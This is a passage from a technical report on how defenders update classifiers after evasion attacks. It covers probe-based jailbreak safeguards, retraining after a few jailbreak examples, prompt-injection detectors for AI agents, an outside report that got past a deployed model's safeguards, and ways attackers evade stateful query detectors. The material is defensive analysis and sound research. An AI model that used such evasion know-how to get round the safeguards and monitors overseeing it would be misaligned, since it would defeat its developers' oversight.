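$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If three positions score −4, −4 and 2, the third carries 99.5% of the weight, and the harmless opening hardly matters. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on any position where the probe wrongly raises the alarm.

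When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores. The combination worked better than two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier made fewer of the same mistakes than the two classifiers did.

The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

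| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Testers' queries | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the old design's rate, testers would have found three or four serious attacks in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could partly be luck. The later rounds also had different bounty terms and questions. In the third design, the bounty hunters missed universal jailbreaks that expert testers outside the programme found, though only with considerable effort and automated tools.

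Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which was measured in 2025 on a different classifier with different rules. The final rate is about a third lower than that of the old design in the table and slightly higher than those of the two intermediate designs. It comes from a month in which the classifier scored live traffic without blocking it.

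The probe also creates a new reason to retrain. Its weights are fitted to one particular model's activations, so a developer who replaces that model needs a new probe, even if nobody has attacked the old one.

### Learning from one example

A written rule helps when the developer knows what to forbid, but often the rule already exists and an attacker has found a way around it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how well a defender can recover after seeing only a few examples of a new type of attack.

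They used six types of jailbreak and three guarded language models. For each type, they gave another language model a successful example, asked it to summarise the approach, and had it write about 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful subjects. They then retrained Llama Guard 2, an openly available safeguard classifier, on the example, the variants and harmless requests.

Retraining after one example of each attack type cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%. It cut the rate by 93.6% for modified versions that the defender had not seen. Averaged over both groups, 12% of attacks still succeeded after retraining on the examples alone, compared with about 1.3% after retraining on the examples and variants of them.

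The researchers also tested defences that don't change the classifier's parameters. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to block, like antivirus signatures. With one example of each attack type, these patterns reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse against unseen versions. Another defence showed the classifier the most similar known attacks with each request. This worked better against unseen versions than the patterns did, but not as well as retraining.

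All the methods increased refusals of harmless requests. Retraining added very few, partly because the researchers reset the threshold afterwards to keep the refusal rate steady. The classifier had also trained on harmless requests from the same collection they used to measure refusals, so it might make more mistakes on other traffic.

Peng and colleagues counted the examples a defender needs but did not measure response latency. They assumed that the defender could recognise successful attacks afterwards. The unseen versions were fixed in advance, so no attacker had adapted them to the retrained classifier. The researchers warn that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks around it. They consider the approach best suited to harm that takes many exchanges, because the defender then has time to act between the first successful attack and the damage.

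### Adversarial training for text

A defender can also generate variants before any attack takes place. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. An agent may read a page in which someone has planted instructions. The paper's detector checks each sentence before the agent reads it and removes those it classifies as malicious.

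Few sentences are malicious in every setting. "Pay this invoice" is normal in a message about bills and suspicious in a hotel review. The detector therefore represents a sentence $s$ by two lists of numbers joined together:

$$x = \big[\,\varphi(s),\;\; \varphi(z) - \varphi(z \text{ without } s)\,\big].$$

Here $\varphi$ is a program that turns text into numbers reflecting its meaning, and $z$ is the user's request followed by the whole document. The second list measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the text around it.

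Many published defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them, so Liu and colleagues tested the detector on both fixed attacks and attacks tuned to the defended agent. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the detector reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 59.6% to zero and that of tuned attacks from 52.5% to 8.0%. It also removed some sentences that the agent needed. With no attack present, the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks with the detector and 65.8% without it.

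The researchers then added adversarial training, which gives a share $\alpha$ of the training weight to altered malicious sentences. In one version, a language model paraphrased the sentences. In the other, a gradient step changed the numbers in $x$ directly, whether or not any real sentence would produce the resulting values. Both worked, and on AgentDojo they could reduce the success of tuned attacks to zero with a modest further loss of completed tasks. Paraphrasing usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness.

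The second version did surprisingly well, given that similar training on altered numbers had failed with Android malware. One possible reason is that $\varphi$ gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, so a small shift in those numbers may resemble a rewording even when it is made without regard to real text.

The effect of adversarial training also varied with the task. It greatly improved security for banking tasks with almost no drop in completed tasks, but for tasks on GitHub, a code-sharing site, it improved security only a little and far fewer tasks were completed. A defender would therefore need to choose $\alpha$ separately for each use. The experiments used fairly cheap models, which Liu and colleagues expect to need such a detector most, because the leading models are getting better at recognising planted instructions themselves.

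### How Anthropic finds attacks and responds

Anthropic gets examples of real attacks from several sources. It has paid bounty hunters to test classifiers, including an updated version that it had not yet deployed. Its own staff search for weaknesses, and government bodies in Britain and the United States have tested various versions of the system. The company also reviews past use for signs of abuse. Some of these attacks become training data. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probe only on exchanges from testers whose work had never been used in training, which implies that training did include exchanges from other testers. They also used internal test attacks to set the small classifier's threshold, which required no retraining.

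Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one update in unusual detail. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. It set them to block many probably harmless requests as well, so that an attack that got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. But researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

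Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. These 18 days are a poor measure of how long retraining takes, because they include weeks of review with the government. Suspending the model had already stopped anyone from using the technique. Anthropic also says the technique gave attackers little that they couldn't get from weaker models.

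The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported. Variants may get past the new classifier more often, as unseen versions did in Peng and colleagues' study. Anthropic reports that US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong, but it gives no figures for variants of the technique.

Anthropic now takes reports of new jailbreaks through a public programme and has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers more than existing tools do, works on many tasks, takes little skill to use or is easy to find. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

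The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. An Anthropic spokesperson had already warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Later updates reduced false positives. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update made the system switch to a less capable model about 85% less often in response to biology questions.

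Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for the next version of the model, but attributes part of the drop to a change in the rules, which now let users search for software vulnerabilities but not build tools to exploit them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the classifier became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

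## What decides whether an evasion leads to an update

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier after outside researchers reported one technique that got past the old one. A phishing page that gets past a commercial detector with a confident score may never lead to a change. The table compares the seven cases. "Unknown" marks answers not found in the published accounts covered here.

| Case | Who noticed | What set off the change | How long it took | Retrained? | Did evasion return? |
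|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF detectors, in laboratories | The researchers who attacked them | A planned experiment | No operator had to respond | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, after early rounds; later, the same attack mostly failed but others worked |
| Cylance antivirus, 2019 | An outside security firm | The firm published the attack | About three days on Cylance's servers, longer on customers' machines | Unknown | Still worked on the home edition after seven weeks; unknown for new variants |
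| Gmail's file-type model | Researchers, some of them at Google | Their own study | Unknown | Yes, on scrambled bytes | The researchers' own attacks fail; otherwise unknown |
| Commercial phishing detector, 2022 | Analysts, if the page's score was uncertain | The analysts' labels | Unknown | Probably, but the schedule is unknown | Unknown |
| Facebook, 2011 | Facebook, in the campaign's eighth hour | A fast-growing phishing campaign | Almost immediate after detection | Unknown for this campaign | Yes, similar attacks continued |
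| Android detectors, in laboratories | Nobody has to notice | A monthly schedule | Up to a month | Yes | Yes, routine updates made some old attacks work again |
| Claude's safeguards, 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | Their report and US export controls | 18 days, including government review | Yes, a new classifier | Rarely for the reported technique; unknown for variants |

Facebook's case is the only one in which a company is known to have caught criminals during an attack and changed its defences in response. Analysts for the phishing detector also labelled pages made by real criminals, but nobody has published what the company then changed. Cylance, Google and Anthropic learned of their weaknesses from researchers who reported or published them, which a criminal using the same techniques would not have done.

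Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) write in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that robust machine learning was reportedly part of Cylance's fix, but the company's own announcements don't make clear whether it retrained.

The table also leaves out undiscovered evasions, so it can't show how long a typical evasion lasts. How long one lasts depends largely on how heavily the attacker uses it.

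### How volume gives an attack away

A simple model, original to this report and with invented figures, shows the effect of volume. An attacker sends $q$ messages an hour, and a share $s$ of them pass the filter. The recipient of each passed message reports it with probability $r$. The defender reacts after $R$ reports and then takes $L$ hours (the response latency) to deploy a countermeasure that stops the evasion completely.

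Reports arrive at an average rate of $qsr$ an hour, so the defender waits about $R/(qsr)$ hours before reacting. The evasion therefore lasts

$$\frac{R}{qsr} + L \text{ hours.}$$

Since $qs$ messages pass every hour, the total that gets through is

$$\frac{R}{r} + qsL.$$

Suppose half of the messages pass, one in 1,000 of those is reported by its recipient, and the defender reacts after 50 reports. Suppose also that each message that passes is worth 2 cents to the attacker.

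| Messages sent an hour | Response latency | Evasion lasts | Messages that pass | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 9 hours | 450,000 | $9,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 100,000 | $2,000 |
| 100 | 8 hours | 42 days | 50,400 | $1,008 |
| 100 | 1 hour | Just under 42 days | 50,050 | $1,001 |

If the defender responds faster, the bulk attacker loses most of his income, because eight-ninths of his messages get through while the defender prepares the countermeasure. The slow attacker loses very little, because nearly all his messages get through before the fiftieth report arrives.

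Reacting to fewer reports has the opposite effect. If the defender acts after 10 reports instead of 50 and still needs eight hours, the slow attacker's income falls to $208, but the bulk attacker still earns $8,200. A low threshold also causes more false alarms, because people report newsletters they are tired of and attackers can file false reports.

Scheduled retraining could stop the slow attacker sooner. If he starts just after a monthly update and the next one stops him, he has 720 hours and earns $720. If he starts at a random point in the month, he earns about $360 on average. But after a full month the defender has only about 36 reports, and the other 35,964 messages that got through may enter the training data as legitimate mail and weaken the new model.

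An attacker who sends only 20 carefully chosen messages produces an average of 0.01 reports. About 99 in 100 such attacks produce no report, so no update follows unless a victim discovers the damage some other way. A defender who fears great harm from a single success can set $R$ to 1, as Anthropic in effect did when it acted on one report, but this works only if someone reports the attack.

### When the attacker gives up

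Attackers have costs too. Let $v$ be the value of a passed message, $c$ the cost of sending one, and $F$ the cost of finding a new evasion after the defender has stopped the last one. The profit from each evasion is

$$(vs - c)\left(\frac{R}{rs} + qL\right) - F.$$

The second bracket is the number of messages he sends before the countermeasure arrives. The attacker stops when the whole expression falls below zero.

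Suppose sending a message costs 0.2 cents and finding a new evasion costs $2,000. Each message earns 1 cent on average, or 0.8 cents after the sending cost. With a latency of eight hours, the bulk attacker profits $5,200 and looks for another evasion. With a latency of one hour, he loses $400. He breaks even at an hour and a half, so a defender who reliably responds faster than that should eventually drive him away.

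The slow attacker can't afford a $2,000 evasion at either speed. He can continue only if he gets one for less than about $800, perhaps by copying someone else's. At that price, even an instant response wouldn't stop him or the bulk attacker, because each sends 100,000 messages before the fiftieth report. To stop them, the defender would have to act on fewer reports, persuade more people to report, or make new evasions more expensive to find.

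### Scalable and targeted attackers

The 2 cents per passed message is far too high for ordinary spam. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) cites a documented campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800, or 0.0008 cents an email. At that rate, the slow attacker would earn 81 cents in six weeks. An attacker who sends few messages therefore needs to earn much more from each success.

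Herley distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many people costs less than twice as much. A targeted attack takes separate effort for each victim, so reaching twice as many people costs twice as much. An attacker who spends an hour on each victim and values his time at the minimum wage can reach only 386 people for $2,800, the amount one spam campaign earned.

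An attack's income is the number of people reached, $N$, times the share who fall for it, $Y$, times the average value of a victim, $V$. For the same spending, a targeted attack ($t$) earns at least as much as a bulk attack ($b$) if

$$\frac{Y_t}{Y_b} \cdot \frac{V_t}{V_b} \ge \frac{N_b}{N_t}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about 900,000. Herley cites an experiment in which personalised phishing emails fooled 72% of recipients and generic ones 16%. That makes the first ratio 4.5, so the targeted attacker's average victim would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as the mass attacker's. Real spam succeeds far less than 16% of the time, which reduces the required difference in value, but the targeted attacker still does best by choosing unusually valuable victims.

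The attacker also has to identify the profitable victims. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) treats this as a classification problem. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he must find signs that are 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it.

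Herley points out that a bulk attack on millions of people is hard to hide, so it alerts defenders and rival attackers. Bulk attackers' income also doesn't rise in proportion to volume, contrary to the simple model. A thief with stolen bank passwords needs money mules, people who receive and forward the stolen money, and each mule is useful only once or twice before the bank starts reversing the transfers. Stealing more passwords brings in little extra money if there aren't enough mules.

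If these arguments are right, defenders will mostly update in response to bulk attacks, and weaknesses that only targeted attackers exploit can remain for a long time. This puts most users at little risk because few of them are worth a targeted attack. An official or a company's finance director is at greater risk.

Language models may have weakened the distinction since Herley wrote, because software can now personalise messages without human effort. By his figures, ordinary spammers could spend only about 0.002 cents a message on personalisation, but people running more valuable frauds could spend more. Varied messages could also delay an update. If people report 50 messages that look unrelated, the defender may not realise that they all exploit the same weakness.

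### Saving an evasion for later

A targeted attacker may also hold back an evasion until he has an important use for it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses this choice for a "cyber resource", a means of exploiting a flaw in a target's computers. Using the resource may reveal it, but while the attacker waits, the target may find and fix the flaw anyway.

They define stealth, $S$, as the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now, and persistence, $P$, as the chance that it will still work if he doesn't. The attacker knows the current stakes but only the probabilities of different future stakes, so he chooses a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it.

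Let $h$ be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and $G$ the average gain when they do. A gain one period later counts for only $w$ times as much, where $w$ is typically about 0.9. The value of the resource, $V$, is then

$$V = h\,(G + wSV) + (1-h)\,wPV.$$

The first term covers periods in which he uses the resource, and the second covers periods in which he waits. Solving for $V$ gives

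$$V = \frac{hG}{1 - wP + hw(P - S)}.$$

The best threshold maximises $V$. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the roll of a die sets the stakes and persistence is 0.8. If stealth is 0.1, the attacker should wait for a 3 or higher. If stealth is 0.8, using the resource doesn't reduce his chances of using it later, so he should use it every time. High persistence and rare, very large stakes also favour waiting.

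When the stakes never change, waiting brings no benefit, so the best policy is to use the resource immediately and for as long as it works. Axelrod and Iliev's example is criminals who exploit stolen credit card data.

They wrote about software flaws and conflicts between states, so applying their model to classifiers is an inference. A spammer's stakes are roughly constant, which suggests he will use a new evasion at once. A spy who wants to get one malicious file to one ministry may hold an evasion back for years. If so, a long period without attacks is weak evidence that nobody has found an evasion.

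An unused evasion probably stays effective for less time than an unused software flaw. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that only 3% to 5% of known flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers were independently rediscovered over three years, whereas monthly retraining may close a gap in a classifier that nobody has noticed. In the die example with a stealth of 0.1, halving the persistence to 0.4 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 2 but reduces the value of the resource by only about 10%. Scheduled retraining might therefore make such an attacker act sooner without making the evasion much less valuable.

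Stealth also works differently for a classifier, because it depends heavily on how much the attacker uses the evasion. In the earlier example, the same evasion lasts nine hours for the bulk attacker and 42 days for the slow one.

A University of Kent blog post objects that the timing model requires its users to guess probabilities and measure things that can't be measured, such as the effect of an attack. The objection is at least as strong for classifiers, because the seven cases provide no direct estimates of stealth or persistence. The model helps explain which attackers would wait, but not how long they would wait.

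### Noticing an evasion without reports

A defender who relies on victims' reports will miss attacks that victims don't notice. Raff and colleagues recommend that experts label a random sample of the classifier's decisions to estimate an upper limit on the share of attacks. If the experts check 3,000 sampled messages and find no evasion, the defender can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of messages are evasive.

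Suppose a mail service handles 10 million messages an hour. The bulk attacker's messages that get past the classifier make up 0.5% of them, so a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly include some. The slow attacker's make up 0.0005%, so the experts would have to check about 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Because labelling is expensive, some systems look for changes in unlabelled data. One way is to compare the features of new inputs with those of the training data, but this also raises alarms about changes that don't affect the classifier's accuracy. A narrower test, margin density, counts the inputs the classifier is uncertain about. An attacker can avoid this test by using only inputs that the classifier confidently accepts.

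Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, propose adding a hidden second model. They split the features into two groups that are about equally informative and train one model on each. Only the first model makes decisions, so an attacker can't learn about the second by sending queries. For example, the first might judge an email by its words and the second by its links and sending time. A spammer who adds harmless words would evade the first, but the second would still classify the message as spam.

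The system tracks how often the models disagree. Let $d_t$ be 1 if they disagree on input $t$ and 0 if they agree. The running average is

$$A_t = \lambda A_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, d_t.$$

Sethi and Kantardzic set $\lambda$ to 499/500, so each new input contributes 1/500 of the updated average. If the average differs from its normal level by more than three times its usual variation, the system requests labels for 500 inputs. It retrains both models only if those labels show that accuracy has fallen.

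The hidden model detected all four simulated attacks, each on a different dataset, while margin density missed them all. The datasets included phishing pages and bots' mouse movements. With the hidden model, the defender needed labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the inputs. On the phishing data, average accuracy was 68.9% without updates, about 90% to 91% with the hidden model, and 93.8% when the defender had a label for every input.

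The test favoured the hidden model because half of the inputs were malicious. Suppose the two models disagree on 2% of ordinary messages and on every evasive one. If half of the messages are evasive, disagreement rises from 2% to 51%. If one in 1,000 is evasive, disagreement rises only to about 2.1%, which may look like normal variation.

For rare attacks, Sethi and Kantardzic suggest giving analysts inputs on which the models disagree. In the mail service, this would leave about 200,000 messages an hour to choose from, including all 50 of the slow attacker's. Analysts would find one of his messages in every 4,000 they checked, compared with one in every 200,000 if they chose at random. This assumes that his alterations never fool the hidden model, but an attacker who copies a genuine message closely enough could fool both models.

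The defender also has to keep the hidden model's features secret. Choosing a new way to split the features at each retraining gives better models after the data change, but it moves some hidden features into the model that attackers can query. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore advise keeping the old split as long as it works.

### When a strict model makes recovery harder

Holding back half the features makes the first model easier to evade. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) that this can be worthwhile, because a model that is very hard to evade may force attackers to make their samples so similar to legitimate data that a retrained model can't tell them apart.

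They illustrate this with inputs that have $N$ yes/no features. Every feature is 1 in legitimate inputs and 0 in malicious ones, and an attacker tries combinations at random. A strict classifier accepts an input only if every feature is 1. With ten features, one combination in 1,024 passes, but it is identical to legitimate data, so retraining on the same features can't block it without also blocking legitimate inputs. The defender has to find new features and collect new data, which takes much longer than retraining.

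A classifier that checks only one feature accepts 512 combinations, half of the total. Only one of these is identical to legitimate data. The defender can stop any of the others by retraining the classifier to check a feature that the attacker left at 0.

The argument depends on the attacker being able to change every feature. If one of the ten is a conserved feature, he can't produce the one combination that the strict classifier accepts. Even if he can change them all, the strict classifier makes the search about 500 times as long, which may take more effort than the attack is worth. Sethi and colleagues are more persuasive about spam and phishing pages, where attackers can change almost everything and have reason to keep trying.

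### Reasons to leave an evasion alone

A defender who notices an evasion and could stop it by retraining may still decide not to. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on other inputs. The ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that the resistant model has accuracy $A - z$ on both attacks and ordinary inputs.

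If every error costs the same, the ordinary model's expected loss is proportional to $(1-p)(1-A) + p$, and the resistant model's to $1 - A + z$. These are equal when

$$z = pA.$$

In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The resistant model is then worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, even before counting the extra cost of training it.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need such a model, but this depends on what a successful attack costs. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, accuracy can fall by nearly 9 percentage points under the same calculation, instead of 0.95.

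The comparison also applies to a routine update that stops one evasion but adds false positives. In the mail service, suppose an update would wrongly block 0.01% of messages, or about 1,000 an hour. That seems acceptable if it stops the bulk attacker's 50,000. If it stops only the slow attacker's 50, it blocks 20 legitimate messages for every unwanted one, so it is worthwhile only if each of his messages does at least 20 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one.

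The defender also has to pay for labels and for checking the new model before release. Raff and colleagues cite costs of $40 to $100,000 for training an ordinary model, and say that training one to resist attacks can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. The cost recurs at every retraining. They also cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies, in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise interviews in 2022 with hundreds of practitioners, whose general response to countermeasures was "Why do so?" Companies may take the threat more seriously now, but with limited staff time they would still have to choose which attacks to deal with first.

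Suppose the bulk and slow attackers use different evasions, and the same engineers need eight hours to stop each one. If they start with the slow attacker, another 400,000 of the bulk attacker's messages will get through, compared with only 400 more of the slow attacker's if they start with the bulk attacker. If a new bulk attack begins every eight hours, the engineers may never get to the slow attacker, even though they know about the attack and could stop it in a day's work.

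## Defences that need retraining and defences that do not

If every new evasion takes engineers eight hours to stop, attackers can create work faster than the engineers can finish it. A defender can leave fewer attacks for retraining by adding measures that don't change the model, or by building a model that certain attacks can't affect.

### Limiting what an attacker can learn

An attacker who tests inputs on the live classifier needs its answers, so the defender can set a rate limit on how many inputs each account may submit. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, compare this to locking an account after several wrong passwords. They point out that evasion researchers usually let the attacker submit unlimited inputs.

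Lowd and Meek's attacker used up to 4,300 queries to shorten his list of added words. Under a limit of 100 queries a day, that takes 43 days from one account, or one day from 43 accounts. If accounts cost $1 each, the limit adds only $43 to the cost of evasion. Rate limits therefore work best where accounts are expensive or slow to obtain. A low limit also hinders legitimate heavy users, such as a company sending invoices.

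The defender can also hide the classifier's outputs. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its model's outputs to the headers of scanned emails. By sending many emails, the researchers collected enough outputs to train a copy of the model, which they used to design emails that evaded the real one. Proofpoint could have removed the outputs from the headers without retraining the model.

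Delaying an answer slows any search in which each query depends on the last result. With a delay of one hour, 60 queries take two and a half days. But legitimate senders also have to wait to learn that a message has disappeared, and attackers can look for indirect signs, such as malware that stops contacting its owner because it has probably been caught. Eykholt and colleagues reply that indirect signs take time to collect, and that attack papers should count this time. Neither rate limits nor hidden answers stop an attacker who guesses well or prepares the input on a copy of the classifier.

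Moving the threshold is the quickest way to change the classifier's decisions, but it stops only inputs that barely passed, and it raises the false positive rate for everyone. The defender can limit the extra false positives by making the change temporary and applying it to only some of the traffic. If a stricter threshold wrongly blocks another 0.1% of messages, a mail service that handles 10 million messages an hour will make 10,000 more errors an hour. Applying the threshold only to new accounts, which send 1% of the messages in this example, would reduce that to 100.

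### Detecting a series of queries

A search by queries usually changes the input a little at a time, so the attacker submits many near copies of it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed looking for these copies in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The detector doesn't have to decide whether any single input is evasive, only whether a series of inputs looks like a search. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual procedure:

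1. The detector reduces each query to a short description and stores it.
2. It compares the description of every new query with the stored ones.
3. If two are more similar than a set threshold allows, it rejects the query or bans the account.

An image can be described by the numbers from a neural network trained to give similar images similar numbers. It can also be described by a hash of its rounded pixel values, a code that is the same whenever the rounded values are the same. Suppose three pixels have the values 101, 148 and 203, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 201. Rounded to the nearest 50, both versions become 100, 150 and 200, so their hashes match.

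The 2019 detector compared queries only within one account, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries across many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) uses hashes, which are much quicker to compare, and checks each query against those of all users. It rejects a matching query instead of banning the account, presumably because a match with another user's query is weak evidence of an attack. Blacklight cut the success rate of some leading attacks to zero.

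*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that later attacks got round defences that look for similar queries. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), such attacks adjust the size and direction of each change so that no two queries are similar enough to match. The defender could treat less similar queries as matches, but this would increase false alarms because harmless queries sometimes resemble one another too.

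The newest detector also tracks how the classifier's scores change over a run of similar queries. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), it caught up to 100% of the queries from four standard attacks, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. A 6% rate is too high for automatic bans. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker and 6% of the others are wrongly flagged, the detector flags about 60 innocent users for every attacker.

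Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight on a network that classifies small photographs. Without a detector, a standard query attack succeeded in all 100 trials. When Blacklight compared each query with the previous 50, the attack succeeded in 24 trials against an ordinary network and 13 against one hardened by adversarial training.

The attacker can hide his search by sending harmless images between the steps. With 35 harmless images after each step, his successes against the hardened network rose from 13 to 23, and with longer gaps he almost always succeeded. The attack took about 15 steps without a detector, so adding 50 harmless images after each step would require nearly 800 submissions. He also has to guess how many queries the detector stores, because he will be caught if he guesses too low and waste time and money if he guesses too high.

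Storing queries for longer makes attacks harder to hide, but it also gives harmless queries more chances to match a stored one. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 117,577 photographs of landmarks, or in two smaller collections. But these were research collections, whereas real users resend the same photo and forward popular pictures. False matches are a bigger problem for email, because a newsletter is sent as thousands of nearly identical messages.

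Detection also changes which searches are cheap. Researchers usually count all queries equally, but a blocked query may lose the attacker an account or prompt a human investigation. Suppose each query costs 0.1 cents and each blocked query also loses the attacker a 50-cent account. A search with 1,000 queries, half of them blocked, costs $251. A more cautious search with 2,000 queries, 100 of them blocked, costs $52. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr redesigned several attacks so that fewer queries were blocked, reducing the number to a few hundred. Eykholt and colleagues cite this work and argue that even a few hundred should be enough to alert a defender who is watching.

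### Scores that padding cannot lower

The toy spam filter fails because harmless words have negative weights. If its owner forbids negative weights, "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda" don't affect the score, and "free pills meeting thesis agenda" scores 5 no matter how many harmless words the spammer adds. The drawback is that harmless words can no longer offset a suspicious word in a legitimate message. A pharmacist's "pills meeting agenda" scored 0.5 under the old filter and passed, but now it scores 3.

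A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature increases. Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, applied this idea at Kaspersky to logs of what a program does as it runs. A new line in the log can never make the program look less malicious, so malware can't undo a detection by acting harmlessly for a while.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove when this protection holds. Let $\varphi(P)$ be the features of program $P$, and let $P'$ be any program the attacker can make from it. If his changes can only raise features, then $\varphi(P) \le \varphi(P')$, and a monotone classifier $f$ gives

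$$f(\varphi(P)) \le f(\varphi(P')).$$

If $P$ is above the threshold, $P'$ is too. The proof holds for any amount of padding, and defenders do not have to retrain when the attacker finds new harmless material to add.

Attackers can easily break the condition on the features. Suppose a detector measures the share of a file's text that consists of one suspicious character. If 20 of 100 characters are suspicious, the share is 20%, but adding 100 other characters reduces it to 10%. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on Windows malware detectors. With a standard set of features that includes such shares, a monotone network resisted the attacks on only 71.5% of files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. With 40 features chosen because attackers can't easily lower them, the monotone network resisted every attack, but it was a poor detector, with an area under the curve of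 69.0%, where guessing would score 50%. A random forest with the same 40 features, which wasn't monotone and had no guarantee, scored 94.6% and resisted 98.5% of the time. This suggests that much of the resistance came from choosing good features.

An earlier monotone malware detector lost about 13% of its detection rate, according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019). Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce this loss with an Android detector called MalSets. It treats an app as a set $S$ of text strings, such as the names of permissions. A language program converts each string $s$ into numbers, from which a network computes 200 values $h_j(s)$. MalSets keeps the highest of each value across all the strings and adds them up:

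$$f(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j \max_{s \in S} h_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Suppose a malicious app's highest values are 5 and 1 on two of the 200. If the attacker adds code with values of 2 and 3, the first maximum stays at 5 and the second rises to 3, and no addition can lower either. Only the final weights have to be non-negative, so the network that computes the values can be as complex as needed. MalSets can also use strings that were not in its training data, which made up 85% of all distinct strings in the test period.

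Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them with 400 labels a month and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. In the version of the experiment with an attack, an attacker with full knowledge of each detector added harmless code to all the malware. The altered apps also entered the monthly training data.

| Detector | F1 score without attack | F1 score under attack | Detected malware that evaded after alteration |
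|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |
| Same design, not monotone | 48.1 | 36.7 | 24.5% |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 7.5 | 79.6% |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |

Retraining on altered apps helped the non-monotone version of MalSets. Without retraining, the same attack evaded that version 96.5% of the time. But the attacker could also keep adding code until the detector was confident enough not to send the app to an analyst, which reduced the F1 score further, to 30.3.

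The table covers only the case where attackers alter all their malware, so it doesn't show that MalSets is the better choice for every defender. If F1 scores changed in proportion to the share of altered malware, MalSets would have the higher score only when that share exceeded 85%, or 54% if attackers also avoided the analysts. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a defender who meets few padded apps would do better without the constraint. MalSets also needed its monthly updates to keep up with ordinary changes in apps, and its F1 score was still low.

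A more basic objection is that attackers can remove or hide content as well as add it. EvadeML deleted objects from PDFs, and several Android attacks encrypt the text that a detector looks for. Herzog and colleagues leave such attacks out of their test and call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. That is a fair reply for conserved features, but encryption hides a feature without removing it, so the defender needs a parser that can uncover it.

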